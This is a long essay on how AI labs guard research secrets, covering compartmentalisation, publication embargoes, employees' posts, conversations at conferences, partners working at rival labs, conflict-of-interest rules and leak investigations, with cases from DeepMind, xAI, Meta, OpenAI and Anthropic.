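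People also differ in how likely they are to disclose something. If a few sociable researchers account for most of the risk, who is on the list matters more than how long it is. The chance that each person discloses may also depend on the number of holders, since something that 200 people know hardly feels like a secret, and one of them may assume that the listener has already heard it. The formula also treats the secret as lost after any disclosure, although a vague remark to a friend outside the field usually goes no further. I would not trust the percentages for any real lab, but it is hard to dispute that the risk grows with more holders and more time.

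### What compartments cost

Secrecy inside a company makes some of its work harder. Two teams may run the same failed experiment because neither is allowed to tell the other about it. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists duplicated work among the harms of labs keeping safety findings from each other, and secrecy between teams in one lab can have the same effect. Conjecture also counted avoiding duplicate projects among the reasons to share information, and thought that nearly all ideas are valuable only because other people can build on them.

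Limiting who holds information also makes debugging harder. Suppose a training run starts to go wrong after a restricted team changes how it prepares the data. The engineer on duty can see the symptoms, but she isn't cleared to know about the change, so she spends two days checking the hardware.

A commenter on Conjecture's policy who worked at Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, warned that waiting for permission from a busy coordinator would slow every project down. The commenter suggested deadlines for replies: the same day for a request to share private information with someone, two days for a request to add a collaborator to a secret project, and five working days for a view on changing the project's label.

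For people outside the company, the most important drawback of limiting information is that safety staff may not learn what they need to. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, as the technique reported in OpenAI's Astra model might, safety researchers should hear about it while the design can still change. But the team can build it without them, so a strict need-to-know rule would exclude them. At Conjecture, only Leahy could see every project, which made it hard for anyone else to judge whether the company was adding to the danger it wanted to reduce. The Lightcone commenter thought this would also be bad for Leahy, who would have nobody to discuss all the projects with, and recommended that two people know everything.

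Keeping secrets can also be lonely. Most of Conjecture's staff were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, largely by talking about their projects. Conjecture treated this as a security problem as well as a personal one, because someone who feels stressed or isolated is more likely to talk. It considered, but did not guarantee, giving people a mix of secret and open work or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project without the technical details.

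Defenders of need-to-know can reply that a lab can recover from most of these drawbacks, for example by repeating an experiment, but can't undo a leak. Clear rules may also save effort, since staff no longer have to work out how to handle each new secret or apologise for keeping it. Quantitative trading firms seem to manage with such limits, and the US National Security Agency probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends access controls and insider-threat programmes for a further reason, which is to stop people from secretly tampering with models.

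These replies are strongest for the details of a valuable method during the months when rivals don't have it. After that the benefit shrinks but the drawbacks continue, and a company that never reviews its labels will keep facing them. The replies are much weaker as a reason to exclude safety staff, because a lab can put some of them on the list. With the invented numbers above, the secret's chance of lasting a year falls from 79% to 74% if the lab adds five safety researchers to a group of 20.

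## Conferences, dinners, group chats and social media

The 20 people on a restricted list still go to conferences, answer messages from old classmates and eat dinner with staff from other labs. How well a lab can control what they say depends mostly on whether someone can check it first, which is possible for a paper but not for a conversation at a party.

### Papers and talks

In publication review, authors send a draft to managers, who may approve it, ask for cuts, delay it or refuse. Companies often have lawyers read it too, partly because most countries won't grant a patent on an invention that is already public. Authors have to complete this review before they submit the paper to a conference, because the conference will send it to anonymous reviewers, some of whom may work for a rival. Some conferences also post every submission online while the reviewers are still reading.

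In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. According to Fortune, the lab introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI so that competitors could not benefit from them. Management imposed the delays and barred other papers outright, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. An embargo can delay a paper by more than six months, since the big conferences take submissions once a year and a paper that misses the deadline may have to wait for the next one.

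DeepMind also held back papers that gave away no method, if its researchers are right. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that they told the Financial Times the lab had withheld work showing weak performance by Google's own models and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Papers about Google's weak results are mainly embarrassing, and Conjecture's policy explicitly refused to treat embarrassment as a reason for secrecy. Delaying the papers about OpenAI may be justified to give it time to fix the problem, but Google's own Project Zero team, which looks for security flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days and then publishes.

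All of this comes from one newspaper report, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Scientists whose papers a manager has blocked are not neutral witnesses. But the report is consistent with what DeepMind told US lawmakers in 2023 about rethinking publication. Fortune was still describing the same rules in August 2026, when it reported a suggestion that they had made the lab less attractive to researchers.

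Even with a perfectly run review, rivals can learn something from the papers that don't appear. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying work on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. A lab that publishes steadily on a topic and then stops gives its competitors a similar clue, although they can't tell from that alone whether the work succeeded.

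The other gap arises when researchers present the paper, because a manager can approve their slides but not their answers to questions. Those questions are often about what the paper left out. At a poster session, where researchers stand beside a printed summary of their work, someone from a competitor can spend ten minutes asking which variants failed and whether the company uses the method in its products.

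### Podcasts, interviews and posts

A company can usually decide whether an employee gives an interview, but it can't approve the answers in advance. The press office may agree on topics with the host and brief the employee, who then talks for an hour to someone skilled at getting past prepared answers.

In January 2026 Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer who had worked at xAI for less than a year, described life inside the company on the podcast Relentless. By the following week he no longer worked there. IBTimes UK's headline, *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*, presents the interview as the cause, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. Wayt and Holmes, in *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers*, wrote only that he left shortly after the podcast came out. They found the interview notable because outsiders rarely hear about the hiccups AI startups have in building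 products for businesses, or the awkward situations that arise when they test their technology on their own staff. Podcast hosts hope to hear such stories, which can be confidential even if they don't reveal any research methods.

The company usually doesn't check an employee's post on X before it appears. If it then orders the employee to delete the post, other people may already have screenshots.

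The best-documented case is also from xAI. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on the company's human data team, posted a list ranking AI models by how well they wrote code. He placed Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below OpenAI's offering and marked it "TBD". By his account, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned instead. Futurism's *Poster's Paradise* quotes him calling the post "very clearly a harmless personal opinion". He said xAI considered even the words "Grok 3 – TBD" confidential, though Elon Musk, the company's founder, had announced the model on X more than a month before.

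De Kraker is right that the model's existence was no secret. xAI would have had a better argument if it had objected to the ranking. An outsider who ranks an unreleased model fourth is guessing, but readers may assume that an employee has seen the test results. De Kraker may have had no results in mind, and "TBD" suggests that he was leaving the question open, but a reader can't tell. A rule against comparing the company's unreleased models with anyone else's could deal with this. Such a rule would be much easier to defend than dismissing someone for mentioning a product that the founder has already advertised.

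Some DeepMind staff are restricted in the opinions they may share, as well as the facts. Many London employees signed a non-disparagement agreement as a condition of their job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. Google has replied that it doesn't hold people to the clause after they leave and that new staff now sign a revised contract, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*. Staff who signed the old version want theirs changed too.

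It is unclear whether Google would enforce the clause, or whether it legally could. One employee told the Post that its purpose, even if unenforceable, is "to basically intimidate people". It seems plausible that the clause has that effect, whatever Google intended, because a researcher deciding whether to post a criticism can't look up how the company has treated such posts and loses nothing by staying quiet. A clause like this also does little for security, because the confidentiality clause already protects the secrets.

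A company can also punish an employee for a post while giving another reason, or be suspected of doing so when the post wasn't the reason. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before. OpenAI said it dismissed them over their handling of information.

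Some secretive employers tell staff not to name their project, or even their employer. AI researchers could hardly hide their employer, because their papers and conference badges usually carry the company's name. Hiding the project is more practical, and Conjecture preferred its staff to do that.

### Group chats

People in a private group chat write as casually as they talk, but every member has a copy of what they write. The company has no copy because the chat is on personal phones and private accounts, so it will probably learn of a leak only if a member reports it or a screenshot gets out.

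Changes in a group chat's membership are also easy to overlook. Suppose eight doctoral students start a chat to complain about their supervisors. Five years later they work for four competing labs, two have invited their partners to join, and one has become a journalist. The chat now connects rival companies, though nobody planned it, and a member answering a friend's question may not think about who else is reading. In some apps, new members can also read everything said before they joined.

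A group chat gives its members more ways to disclose something by accident. For example, if someone posts a rumour that a lab has abandoned a certain architecture, an employee of that lab might react with a laughing face, or an employee who is usually the first to correct mistakes might say nothing. Members who know these employees well can sometimes tell from either response whether the rumour is true.

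A lab could ban private group chats with people outside the company, but it would struggle to detect violations, and the ban would cut staff off from friends and from much of the field's ordinary discussion. A narrower rule, that staff write nothing in a chat that they wouldn't post publicly, is easier to follow. The main attraction of a private chat is that people can be less careful there, so many staff who accept the rule will probably leave these chats over time.

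### Dinners and parties

RAND's experts feared leaks at dinners and parties, where nobody reviews remarks beforehand and there is no written record. If a remark later causes trouble, the only evidence is the memory of guests who may have been drinking. If the frontier labs give staff guidance for these events, it isn't public.

Alcohol makes people less careful, but politeness may do more damage. When someone describes an embarrassing failure at her own lab, it feels cold to offer nothing in return, so researchers usually respond with a similar story. A person trying to extract information can exploit this by sharing a harmless or invented confidence first. Another old trick is to say something slightly wrong about the target's specialty and wait for the correction. Experts find it very hard to let an error pass, and correcting one doesn't feel like disclosure because nobody asked a question.

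Friendship makes the rule harder to apply because the speaker trusts the listener, often with good reason. But a friend at another lab who learns something useful must either pretend at work not to know it, or use it and expose both of them.

Some private events adopt the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who was there. The rule protects a speaker's anonymity but not her employer's secrets, since it expressly allows participants to use what she says. She also remains bound by her contract.

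### One question at a conference dinner

Suppose a university group publishes a change to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. The change cuts the computing needed to train small models by a fifth. Ana's lab has tried it on a large model, and the first run became unstable. Her team then lengthened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the adjustments start small and grow, and kept most of the saving. At dinner Ben, who is friendly and works for a rival lab, asks her whether the method works on large models.

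Ana could tell him, "Yes, if you lengthen the warm-up." Ben would then know that the method works, that the obvious first attempt fails, and how to fix it. He would also know that her lab thought the idea worth an expensive run, and he might guess that its next model will use it. Ana would probably have given away a trade secret, because her lab's result isn't public even though the original paper is.

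She could instead smile and say, "I wouldn't write it off." That still answers Ben's yes-or-no question, though it feels much safer and she could call it an opinion if anyone challenged her. He doesn't know about the warm-up, but when his own first run becomes unstable he will look for a fix instead of giving up. The more expensive the test, the more such a hint is worth. It is less reliable than a full answer, since Ana may just be polite about other people's papers, and Ben will judge it partly by how well he knows her.

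A third reply is "I don't talk about what we have or haven't tried." Ben learns nothing from this, as long as Ana would have said the same if the method had failed or if her lab had never heard of it. But if she said "I can't tell you our result," he would learn that there is one.

Ana can also point Ben to public work by saying, "Two groups have tested it on bigger models. One still saw the gain and the other didn't." This gives him something useful and keeps the conversation going without revealing her lab's result. But if she mentions only the favourable study, or adds that the second group was careless, she hints at that result. She should recommend whatever she would have recommended before her lab ran the test, which takes some discipline because she now knows which study is right.

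### Why a refusal has to be routine

Ana's refusal can give away the answer if she refuses only when she has something to hide, as many people do. They laugh and say not to bother when asked about a method that failed, but become discreet when asked about one that worked. A listener who has noticed this habit can take a refusal to mean that the method worked.

Let *p* be the chance Ben gives the method before he asks. Let *a* be the chance that Ana refuses to answer if the method works, and *b* the chance that she refuses if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, once she has refused, Ben should put the chance that it works at

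*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that a method works. Ana always refuses to answer when a method works, but refuses only 40% of the time when it fails. Her refusal raises his estimate to 71%. If two of her colleagues with the same habit also refuse, his estimate rises to 94%, assuming each decides independently. If staff refuse equally often whether or not a method works, their refusals don't change his estimate, however many people he asks.

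Refusing to answer protects a secret only if staff also refuse when they have nothing to hide, and only if their colleagues refuse the same questions. The easiest rule to remember is probably that staff may discuss anything the lab has published and nothing else about its training runs. This rule forbids more than it needs to, and a researcher will sometimes sound absurd when she declines to confirm that her lab didn't try an obviously bad idea. A narrower rule would let her talk more, but she would have to decide on the spot, case by case, whether a particular failure was worth hiding.

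Rehearsing one sentence also reduces unintended signals, such as a pause before answering or a glance at a colleague. It can't remove them entirely, and an old friend will notice more of them than a stranger.

### When the lab sells shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). A listing adds limits on what staff may say that are unrelated to research secrets, and these limits change as the share sale proceeds.

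Under the Securities Act of 1933, a US company may not offer its shares until it has publicly filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law defines an offer broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. Rule 135 still allows a company to announce a planned sale if it sticks to basic facts. Anthropic (2026) did so on 1 June, stating in a short notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, that it had not set the price or number of shares, and that the notice was not an offer to sell.

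Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. After filing, a company can pitch to investors, but it has to make any written pitch mainly through the prospectus. Companies commonly keep staff quiet for another 25 days after trading begins, which for Anthropic means until mid-December.

In the months before a company lists its shares, an engineer creates a problem by posting that revenue has doubled and that everyone can soon own a piece of the company, even if both statements are true. If the SEC treats the post as the company's own publicity, it may delay the sale, and buyers may later have grounds to demand their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's shares went on sale, and Google added the text to its prospectus to reduce its legal risk. Ordinary research talks are much less of a concern, because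 the rules allow factual information of the kind a company already releases regularly. Staff mainly have to avoid discussing the share sale, finances and forecasts.

Once a lab's shares are publicly traded, the main danger for staff is insider trading. If a researcher tells a friend about a failed training run, an early launch or other news that an investor would consider important, and the friend trades on it, both may have broken the law. Prosecutors have to show that the researcher gained something from the tip, but the US Supreme Court has held that giving the information as a gift to a relative or friend who trades on it is enough. Staff at Google and Meta have worked under these rules for years.

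A separate SEC rule, Regulation FD, forbids a listed company from giving important information to selected investors before everyone else. It applies to senior officials and staff who regularly deal with investors, and it expressly excludes an employee who leaks in breach of a duty to the company. Ana's remark to Ben would therefore not put her employer in breach of the rule.

A stock market listing changes which listeners are risky. A friend outside the field can't use a training method, or a launch date as a trade secret, but she or a spouse can buy shares based on what they hear.

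## Partners, relatives and housemates at rival labs

Researchers meet at university or at one lab and later take jobs at different ones, so some couples and housemates are bound to work at rival labs. This matters because a rival lab's employees are the people best able to use a secret they hear.

Suppose that Ana and Ben, the researchers at the conference dinner, end up living together. Ana's confidentiality agreement forbids her to tell Ben her lab's secrets, and she can refuse his questions as routinely as before. But Ben sees her come home at three in the morning for two weeks and then, one evening, open a bottle of wine. If he knows roughly what she works on, he can guess that a large training run went wrong and that her team has fixed it. Their finances are a separate problem because, if Ben owns shares in his lab, Ana's household may gain when her own employer loses.

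Companies deal with these situations through conflict-of-interest rules. A conflict of interest is a personal tie or stake that could pull an employee's conduct away from the employer's interest. Having one is not misconduct, but the employee must usually disclose it and let someone else decide whether it matters.

### What the public codes require

Google's public code of conduct covers this case most directly. It acknowledges that some staff will have "family or other personal relationships with people employed by our competitors" and says that common sense applies. Staff are told, "Don't tell your significant other or family members anything confidential", and not to ask them for confidential information about their company.

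Google put this clause in its chapter on confidentiality. The chapter on conflicts of interest covers investments, outside jobs and relationships within Google, and it bars romantic partners from supervising each other, even as technical lead on a single project. A Google researcher whose partner works for OpenAI therefore seems to have nothing to report until a situation at work could create a conflict. She should then raise it with her manager and the Ethics & Business Integrity team.

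Google also tells staff who end up with a competitor's confidential information to contact its lawyers immediately. If Ana worked there and Ben complained over breakfast about a failed run, the rule, read literally, would require her to report a remark that could get him fired, which few people would do.

The code Meta (2026) issued in February is broader. It recognises a possible conflict when employees, or in some cases their close family members, have "business, financial or close personal relationships" with a competitor. Staff should discuss a possible conflict with their manager rather than decide for themselves whether they have one. If the company's conflicts policy requires it, they also submit a request through an online tool, and the manager and sometimes a dedicated team review it. However, most of Meta's examples concern outside work, investments and supervising a relative, and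 none involves a partner's job at a competitor, so an employee whose partner has such a job could reasonably conclude that she had nothing to submit. The code is clearer about conversation at home, where it counts even accidental hints to friends or family about unreleased features as leaks.

Microsoft's *Achieving our mission*, the online version of its code, tells staff to avoid or withdraw from situations where a personal relationship might influence their decisions. It warns that a conflict can exist "even if we are convinced that our decisions will not be affected". NVIDIA's *Our Code* only lists "personal relationships" among the things that may create a conflict. Staff with a conflict must immediately withdraw from any decision it affects, and can ask the company's employment lawyers for guidance. The *Code of Conduct* of Alphabet, Google's parent company, asks whether an action could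 create an incentive to benefit friends or family at the company's expense. That test suits a purchase or a hire better than a relationship, because few people start relationships for business reasons.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule for staff whose partners work at competitors. OpenAI's board issued a new conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, according to *OpenAI’s Sam Altman returns to board after investigation*, but the announcement gives little detail about what ordinary researchers must disclose. Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, so it must publish a code of conduct covering all employees, but the code need not mention partners.

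### What a company can do about a conflict

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, described a graded system for staff who investigate grants. These staff update a list of their conflicts of interest at least once a year, and the organisation's lawyers pick out the ones that matter. The lawyers may then require the employee to tell the others who approve the grant, or bring in an independent reviewer. The strongest step is recusal, where the employee stays out of the decision entirely.

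A lab could use the same steps when Ana has to make a particular decision, such as whether to hire someone from Ben's team or buy a service from his employer. But recusal doesn't change what she already knows. To limit what she knows, her lab would have to keep her off projects that overlap with Ben's, and it can't easily tell which ones do. Ben's own agreement forbids him to tell her what he is working on, and if he told her anyway, she shouldn't pass it on. She can disclose his employer, his public job title and any large stake he holds, but her lab has to guess what he is working on.

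The codes also leave open when staff should disclose a relationship. Meta doesn't define a "close personal relationship", so Ana can't tell whether she should have disclosed hers after the third date or when Ben moved in. A lab could tie disclosure to a visible event, such as sharing a home. That rule would miss some serious relationships, but staff wouldn't have to judge whether theirs was close enough to report.

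She might also prefer not to tell her manager first, since her manager decides her promotions. An ethics or legal team could keep the details private and tell the manager only what restriction applies.

Rules for the home are easier to adopt than moving people between projects. Ana can take confidential calls in another room with headphones on, lock her screen when she gets up and keep work messages off the tablet she shares with Ben. Meta tells staff who work from home not to reveal confidential information in front of anyone, which presumably includes a partner. In a small flat, it may be impossible to keep Ben from overhearing, and a lab that cares about this should give Ana somewhere else to take the call.

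An employee can lose her job because her partner overheard her work calls, as happened at the oil company BP. In February 2024 the SEC charged a Houston man with insider trading. His wife, who worked for BP, had been working from home a few feet away from him when he overheard her calls about a company BP planned to buy. He bought shares in that company and made $1.76 million. When he confessed to her, she reported it to BP, which found no evidence that she had knowingly leaked anything but dismissed her.

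Changing an employee's role is the most drastic remedy short of dismissal. It might make sense if Ana led a secret project and Ben led his lab's work on the same problem, but it would make no sense if she maintained the payroll software.

Companies can manage conflicts of interest much more easily when both partners work for them, because they know both jobs and can move either person. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* of Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, requires staff to disclose relationships with colleagues to human resources and keeps romantic partners off the same team.

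### Holden Karnofsky and the two labs

Karnofsky's case involved disclosure, resignation and a change of employer. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, which also put Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, on OpenAI's board. It disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, one of them Dario Amodei, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

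Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties that August. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explained that some of these notices seemed to intrude needlessly on the private lives of its employees and the people it funded. People who approve grants still consider relationships beforehand. That is probably the right model for most lab employees too, since the person making the decision needs to know about a relationship and the public usually doesn't. It is less clearly right for a board member of a company that claims to serve humanity.

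The Amodei siblings left OpenAI in late 2020 to found a rival, Anthropic (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, was a director of OpenAI at the time. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* (Loeber) dates his resignation to autumn 2021 and reports that he cited a potential conflict because of her role at Anthropic. The exact date is unclear, as is whether he stayed out of some board discussions before he resigned.

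That account of his reason is second-hand but plausible. Karnofsky later said of Anthropic in an interview, "I'm as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be with this organization." Resignation also suits a director better than recusal. A researcher can avoid one project, but a director of an AI lab would have to sit out most board discussions because they involve competitors.

After he left the board, Karnofsky relied largely on disclosure. He wrote that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, and that his wife had made a non-binding pledge to give away 80% of her Anthropic shares. When he announced a later job, he said it gave him no authority over grants and left readers to decide how much to discount his arguments. Disclosure lets listeners allow for the conflict, but they have no good way to work out how much to allow.

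In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. He no longer had to keep his work secret from his wife's company, but he now worked at a company where she was president. Mathews and Goldman report that he answered to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Whether this kept him out of her line of command depends on whom Kaplan answered to.

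### Barret Zoph's departure from Thinking Machines

A case from January 2026 is much less clear, and it involves a relationship with a colleague. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report about Barret Zoph, co-founder and chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab. According to the Journal's sources, the chief executive, Mira Murati, discovered in summer 2025 that Zoph was in a relationship with a junior employee who did not report to him. He reportedly denied it at first and confirmed it later. After a break, he returned in July to a technical role with fewer responsibilities.

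The Journal's report doesn't establish why Zoph's job changed. It looks like the kind of change a conflict rule might produce, but Zoph told the newspaper that managers commonly go back to individual work.

Murati dismissed Zoph in mid-January, about half a year after reportedly learning of the relationship. Two days before the dismissal, he and two others had pressed for him to have more power over decisions. Murati told staff about problems with his performance and conduct. Zoph says the company dismissed him only after it learned he was leaving, and that it never gave him performance or unethical conduct as a reason. OpenAI, his former employer, announced his return the day his departure became public.

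Wired reported a separate allegation, from an unnamed source close to Thinking Machines, that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors. Wired could not verify this with him, and an OpenAI executive told staff that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. None of these accounts connects the alleged sharing with the relationship. The relationship alone is a doubtful explanation for the dismissal, given the six-month gap, though The Independent's headline puts the relationship first.

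### What auditors and lawyers do

Other professions have more exact rules. Under the SEC's rules for auditors, an accounting firm loses its independence from a client if a close relative of someone on the audit has a job at the client that influences its accounts. Close relatives are spouses, spousal equivalents, parents, children and siblings. They may hold most other jobs at the client. The rule on financial ties is stricter, and an auditor's spouse may not own even one share in the client.

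A lab could make its rules as precise as these, specifying which relatives and which jobs matter, so that most staff can easily see that they have nothing to disclose. The purpose of these rules applies less well to lab researchers, because investors rely on auditors to be neutral, but nobody expects a researcher at one lab to be neutral about another. Outside evaluators are much more like auditors. An evaluator whose wife owns shares in the lab whose model he is testing has the same conflict as an auditor whose wife owns shares in a client, and the lab's safety claims may rest partly on his report.

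Lawyers face a problem closer to Ana's, because they have to keep secrets as well as stay loyal. The American Bar Association's model rules advise that lawyers closely related by blood or marriage ordinarily may not represent opposing parties in the same matter unless each client gives informed consent. The restriction applies only to the related lawyers, so others at their firms can usually take the case. California also requires lawyers to tell a client in writing if they live with the opposing lawyer, which would cover housemates.

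Labs could adopt the idea that a conflict applies only to the person who has it, so the rest of the team can keep working. But opposing lawyers know they are on the same case because both names are on the filings, while Ana and Ben may never learn that their projects overlap. A lawsuit also ends eventually, and a lawyer who betrays a client can lose their licence to practise, whereas AI researchers don't have a licence.

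Under a US insider-trading rule that the SEC adopted in 2000, a person who receives important unpublished information from a spouse, parent, child or sibling is presumed to owe that relative a duty to keep it confidential, and can break the law by trading on it. The recipient can rebut this presumption by showing that, given how the two had treated such information in the past, there was no reason to think the relative expected secrecy. The presumption doesn't cover unmarried partners or housemates, but a habit of sharing confidences can create the same duty.

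That presumption doesn't give Ana permission to confide in Ben. It makes the listener liable, but she still owes her employer the same duty. The rule is also easier to follow in stock trading, where the listener only has to refrain from trading and a broker has a record of any trade he makes. If Ana tells Ben that an approach failed, he can't forget it when his team discusses the same approach. A lab can still assume, as the rule does, that people who live together tell each other things, and plan for that without accusing anyone.

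### What an employer may ask

California's leading case on a partner at a competitor is *Rulon-Miller v. IBM* (1984). Virginia Rulon-Miller managed a sales team at IBM in San Francisco and was dating a former IBM salesman who had joined a rival. Her superiors had known about the relationship when they promoted her. Her manager then told her it was a conflict of interest and gave her a few days to think it over, but the next day he said he had made the decision for her and removed her from her job. A jury awarded her $300,000, and the appeals court upheld the award.

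IBM lost largely because of its own policies, which promised staff privacy outside work unless their private conduct affected the job. The court also found no evidence of a real conflict, since the employee had no sensitive information that would have helped the competitor. A researcher who knows her lab's unreleased training methods would have more trouble arguing that there was no conflict. Her privacy argument would also be weaker if her company had warned her in writing that it might restrict her work.

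California also forbids employers to discriminate by marital status, so a lab plainly could not legally refuse to hire married people because they might talk at home. In *Chen v. County of Orange* (2002), an appeals court held that the ban covers worse treatment for being married, but not for being married to a particular person. A rule that restricts anyone who lives with a competitor's employee is therefore legally safer than one that applies only to spouses.

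California's labour code gives some protection to lawful conduct outside working hours, but less than its wording suggests. In *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003), a manager dismissed after a relationship with a subordinate argued that the code protected him. The court held that the code created no new rights and only helped employees enforce rights they already had. The state constitution's right to privacy does bind private employers, so a lab that demanded access to a couple's messages would need a very good reason. It could much more easily justify asking where an employee's partner works.

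European data-protection law also affects how labs with offices there can record employees' partners. In 2022 the EU's highest court considered a Lithuanian law that put declarations of interests online, and held that the name of a spouse or partner can reveal someone's sexual orientation, which the law treats as especially sensitive data. A lab can avoid most of this problem by recording the partner's employer but not their name.

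### Whether strict rules encourage concealment

The main practical objection to these rules is that people will hide their relationships. If Ana expects to lose her project, she can keep it by saying nothing, and her lab has no decent way to find out. A concealed relationship is also worse for security than an open one, because Ana can't ask for advice when Ben lets something slip, and anyone who discovers the secret can threaten to reveal it.

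A strict rule can remove less risk than a mild one if it leads fewer couples to disclose. Suppose a mild rule, which only keeps staff out of decisions and sets precautions at home, halves the risk from each couple who disclose, and 90% do. It removes 45% of the total risk. A strict rule that moves people off sensitive projects might remove 90% of the risk from each couple who disclose, but if only 30% do, it removes 27% of the total. The strict rule does better only if more than half of couples disclose. These numbers are invented, and no lab has published real ones.

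Defenders of disclosure can reply that a rule against hiding a relationship is easier to make fair than a rule against having one. An employer can leave the relationship alone and punish only lying about it, and many people would rather submit a two-line form than risk punishment. This argument works best when the form requires little information and staff know in advance what will happen after they disclose. It fails if a lab promises light treatment and then quietly sidelines the first person who discloses, because colleagues in the same position will hear about it.

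## How suspected leaks are investigated and punished

Leak investigations usually begin with something visible, such as a news story that quotes an internal memo or a departing engineer who doesn't return a laptop. Employers may never suspect a leak between romantic partners who hide their relationship. Investigators find out who had access to the information, read messages on company systems and question the people they suspect. The company then decides whether to warn someone, dismiss them or sue.

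### From suspicion to a decision

When a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the company's security team reportedly feeds the text into a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The system looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. This account comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The company has also advertised for investigators to find insider threats by "correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*.

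Access records show who could have leaked a document, but the list is often long. Suppose a newspaper quotes a memo that 400 people opened, and later a second document that 300 people opened. Forty people opened both. If one reader leaked both documents, that person is among the 40. But if two people each leaked one, investigators may question 40 innocent employees while both leakers are outside that group. They will also miss anyone who heard about the memo without opening it.

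An interview can establish what the records don't show, because people sometimes confess. The interview is also when employees can harm themselves most, since anything they admit may be used against them in a lawsuit or prosecution.

A company needs much less evidence to dismiss someone than to win in court. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can usually dismiss them on suspicion alone, or for refusing to answer questions, unless its real reason is illegal. In Britain, an employer generally needs reasonable grounds and a reasonable investigation to dismiss someone for misconduct, if that person has worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal. Neither the company nor the employee has much reason to publicise a warning, so the punishments that become public are probably harsher than the typical one.

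### Meta's dismissals

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg complained to Meta's staff that everything he said leaked to the press. Meta then warned in a memo that leakers could lose their jobs, and the memo soon leaked too (Fortune, 2025).

Four weeks later, on 27 February, Meta confirmed that it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and said it expected to fire more. According to *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025), memos and recordings of internal meetings had recently reached the press.

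eNCA's *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that company policy forbids leaking internal information "no matter the intent". Under that rule, an employee who sends a reporter evidence of a danger commits the same offence as one who passes on gossip about Zuckerberg, and investigators don't have to judge motives.

### xAI's suits against an engineer and OpenAI

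According to Procopio's *California's Ban on Non-Competes Is Reshaping Competition Through Trade Secret Litigation*, companies in California often turn to trade-secret law because the state voids noncompetes, and its courts see more trade-secret cases than any other state's.

On 28 August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. In its complaint, xAI accused him of taking secrets about its Grok model and said he had resigned three days after selling about $7 million of his xAI shares. It also said he admitted the theft in writing when confronted, with a criminal lawyer present (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). Li has since denied wrongdoing.

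*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, summarises the dispute between xAI and Li, including his court filings. xAI alleges that Li uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to his filings. On 2 September a judge barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that any confidential information he held had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Li then had to choose between answering xAI's questions, which could help prosecutors, and staying silent, which xAI could ask the civil court to hold against him. The suit was still open in June 2026.

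xAI sued OpenAI as well, in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI in one summer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. She found that even if former employees had stolen secrets, xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged the theft or received anything. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but Lin replied that it should have done so before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

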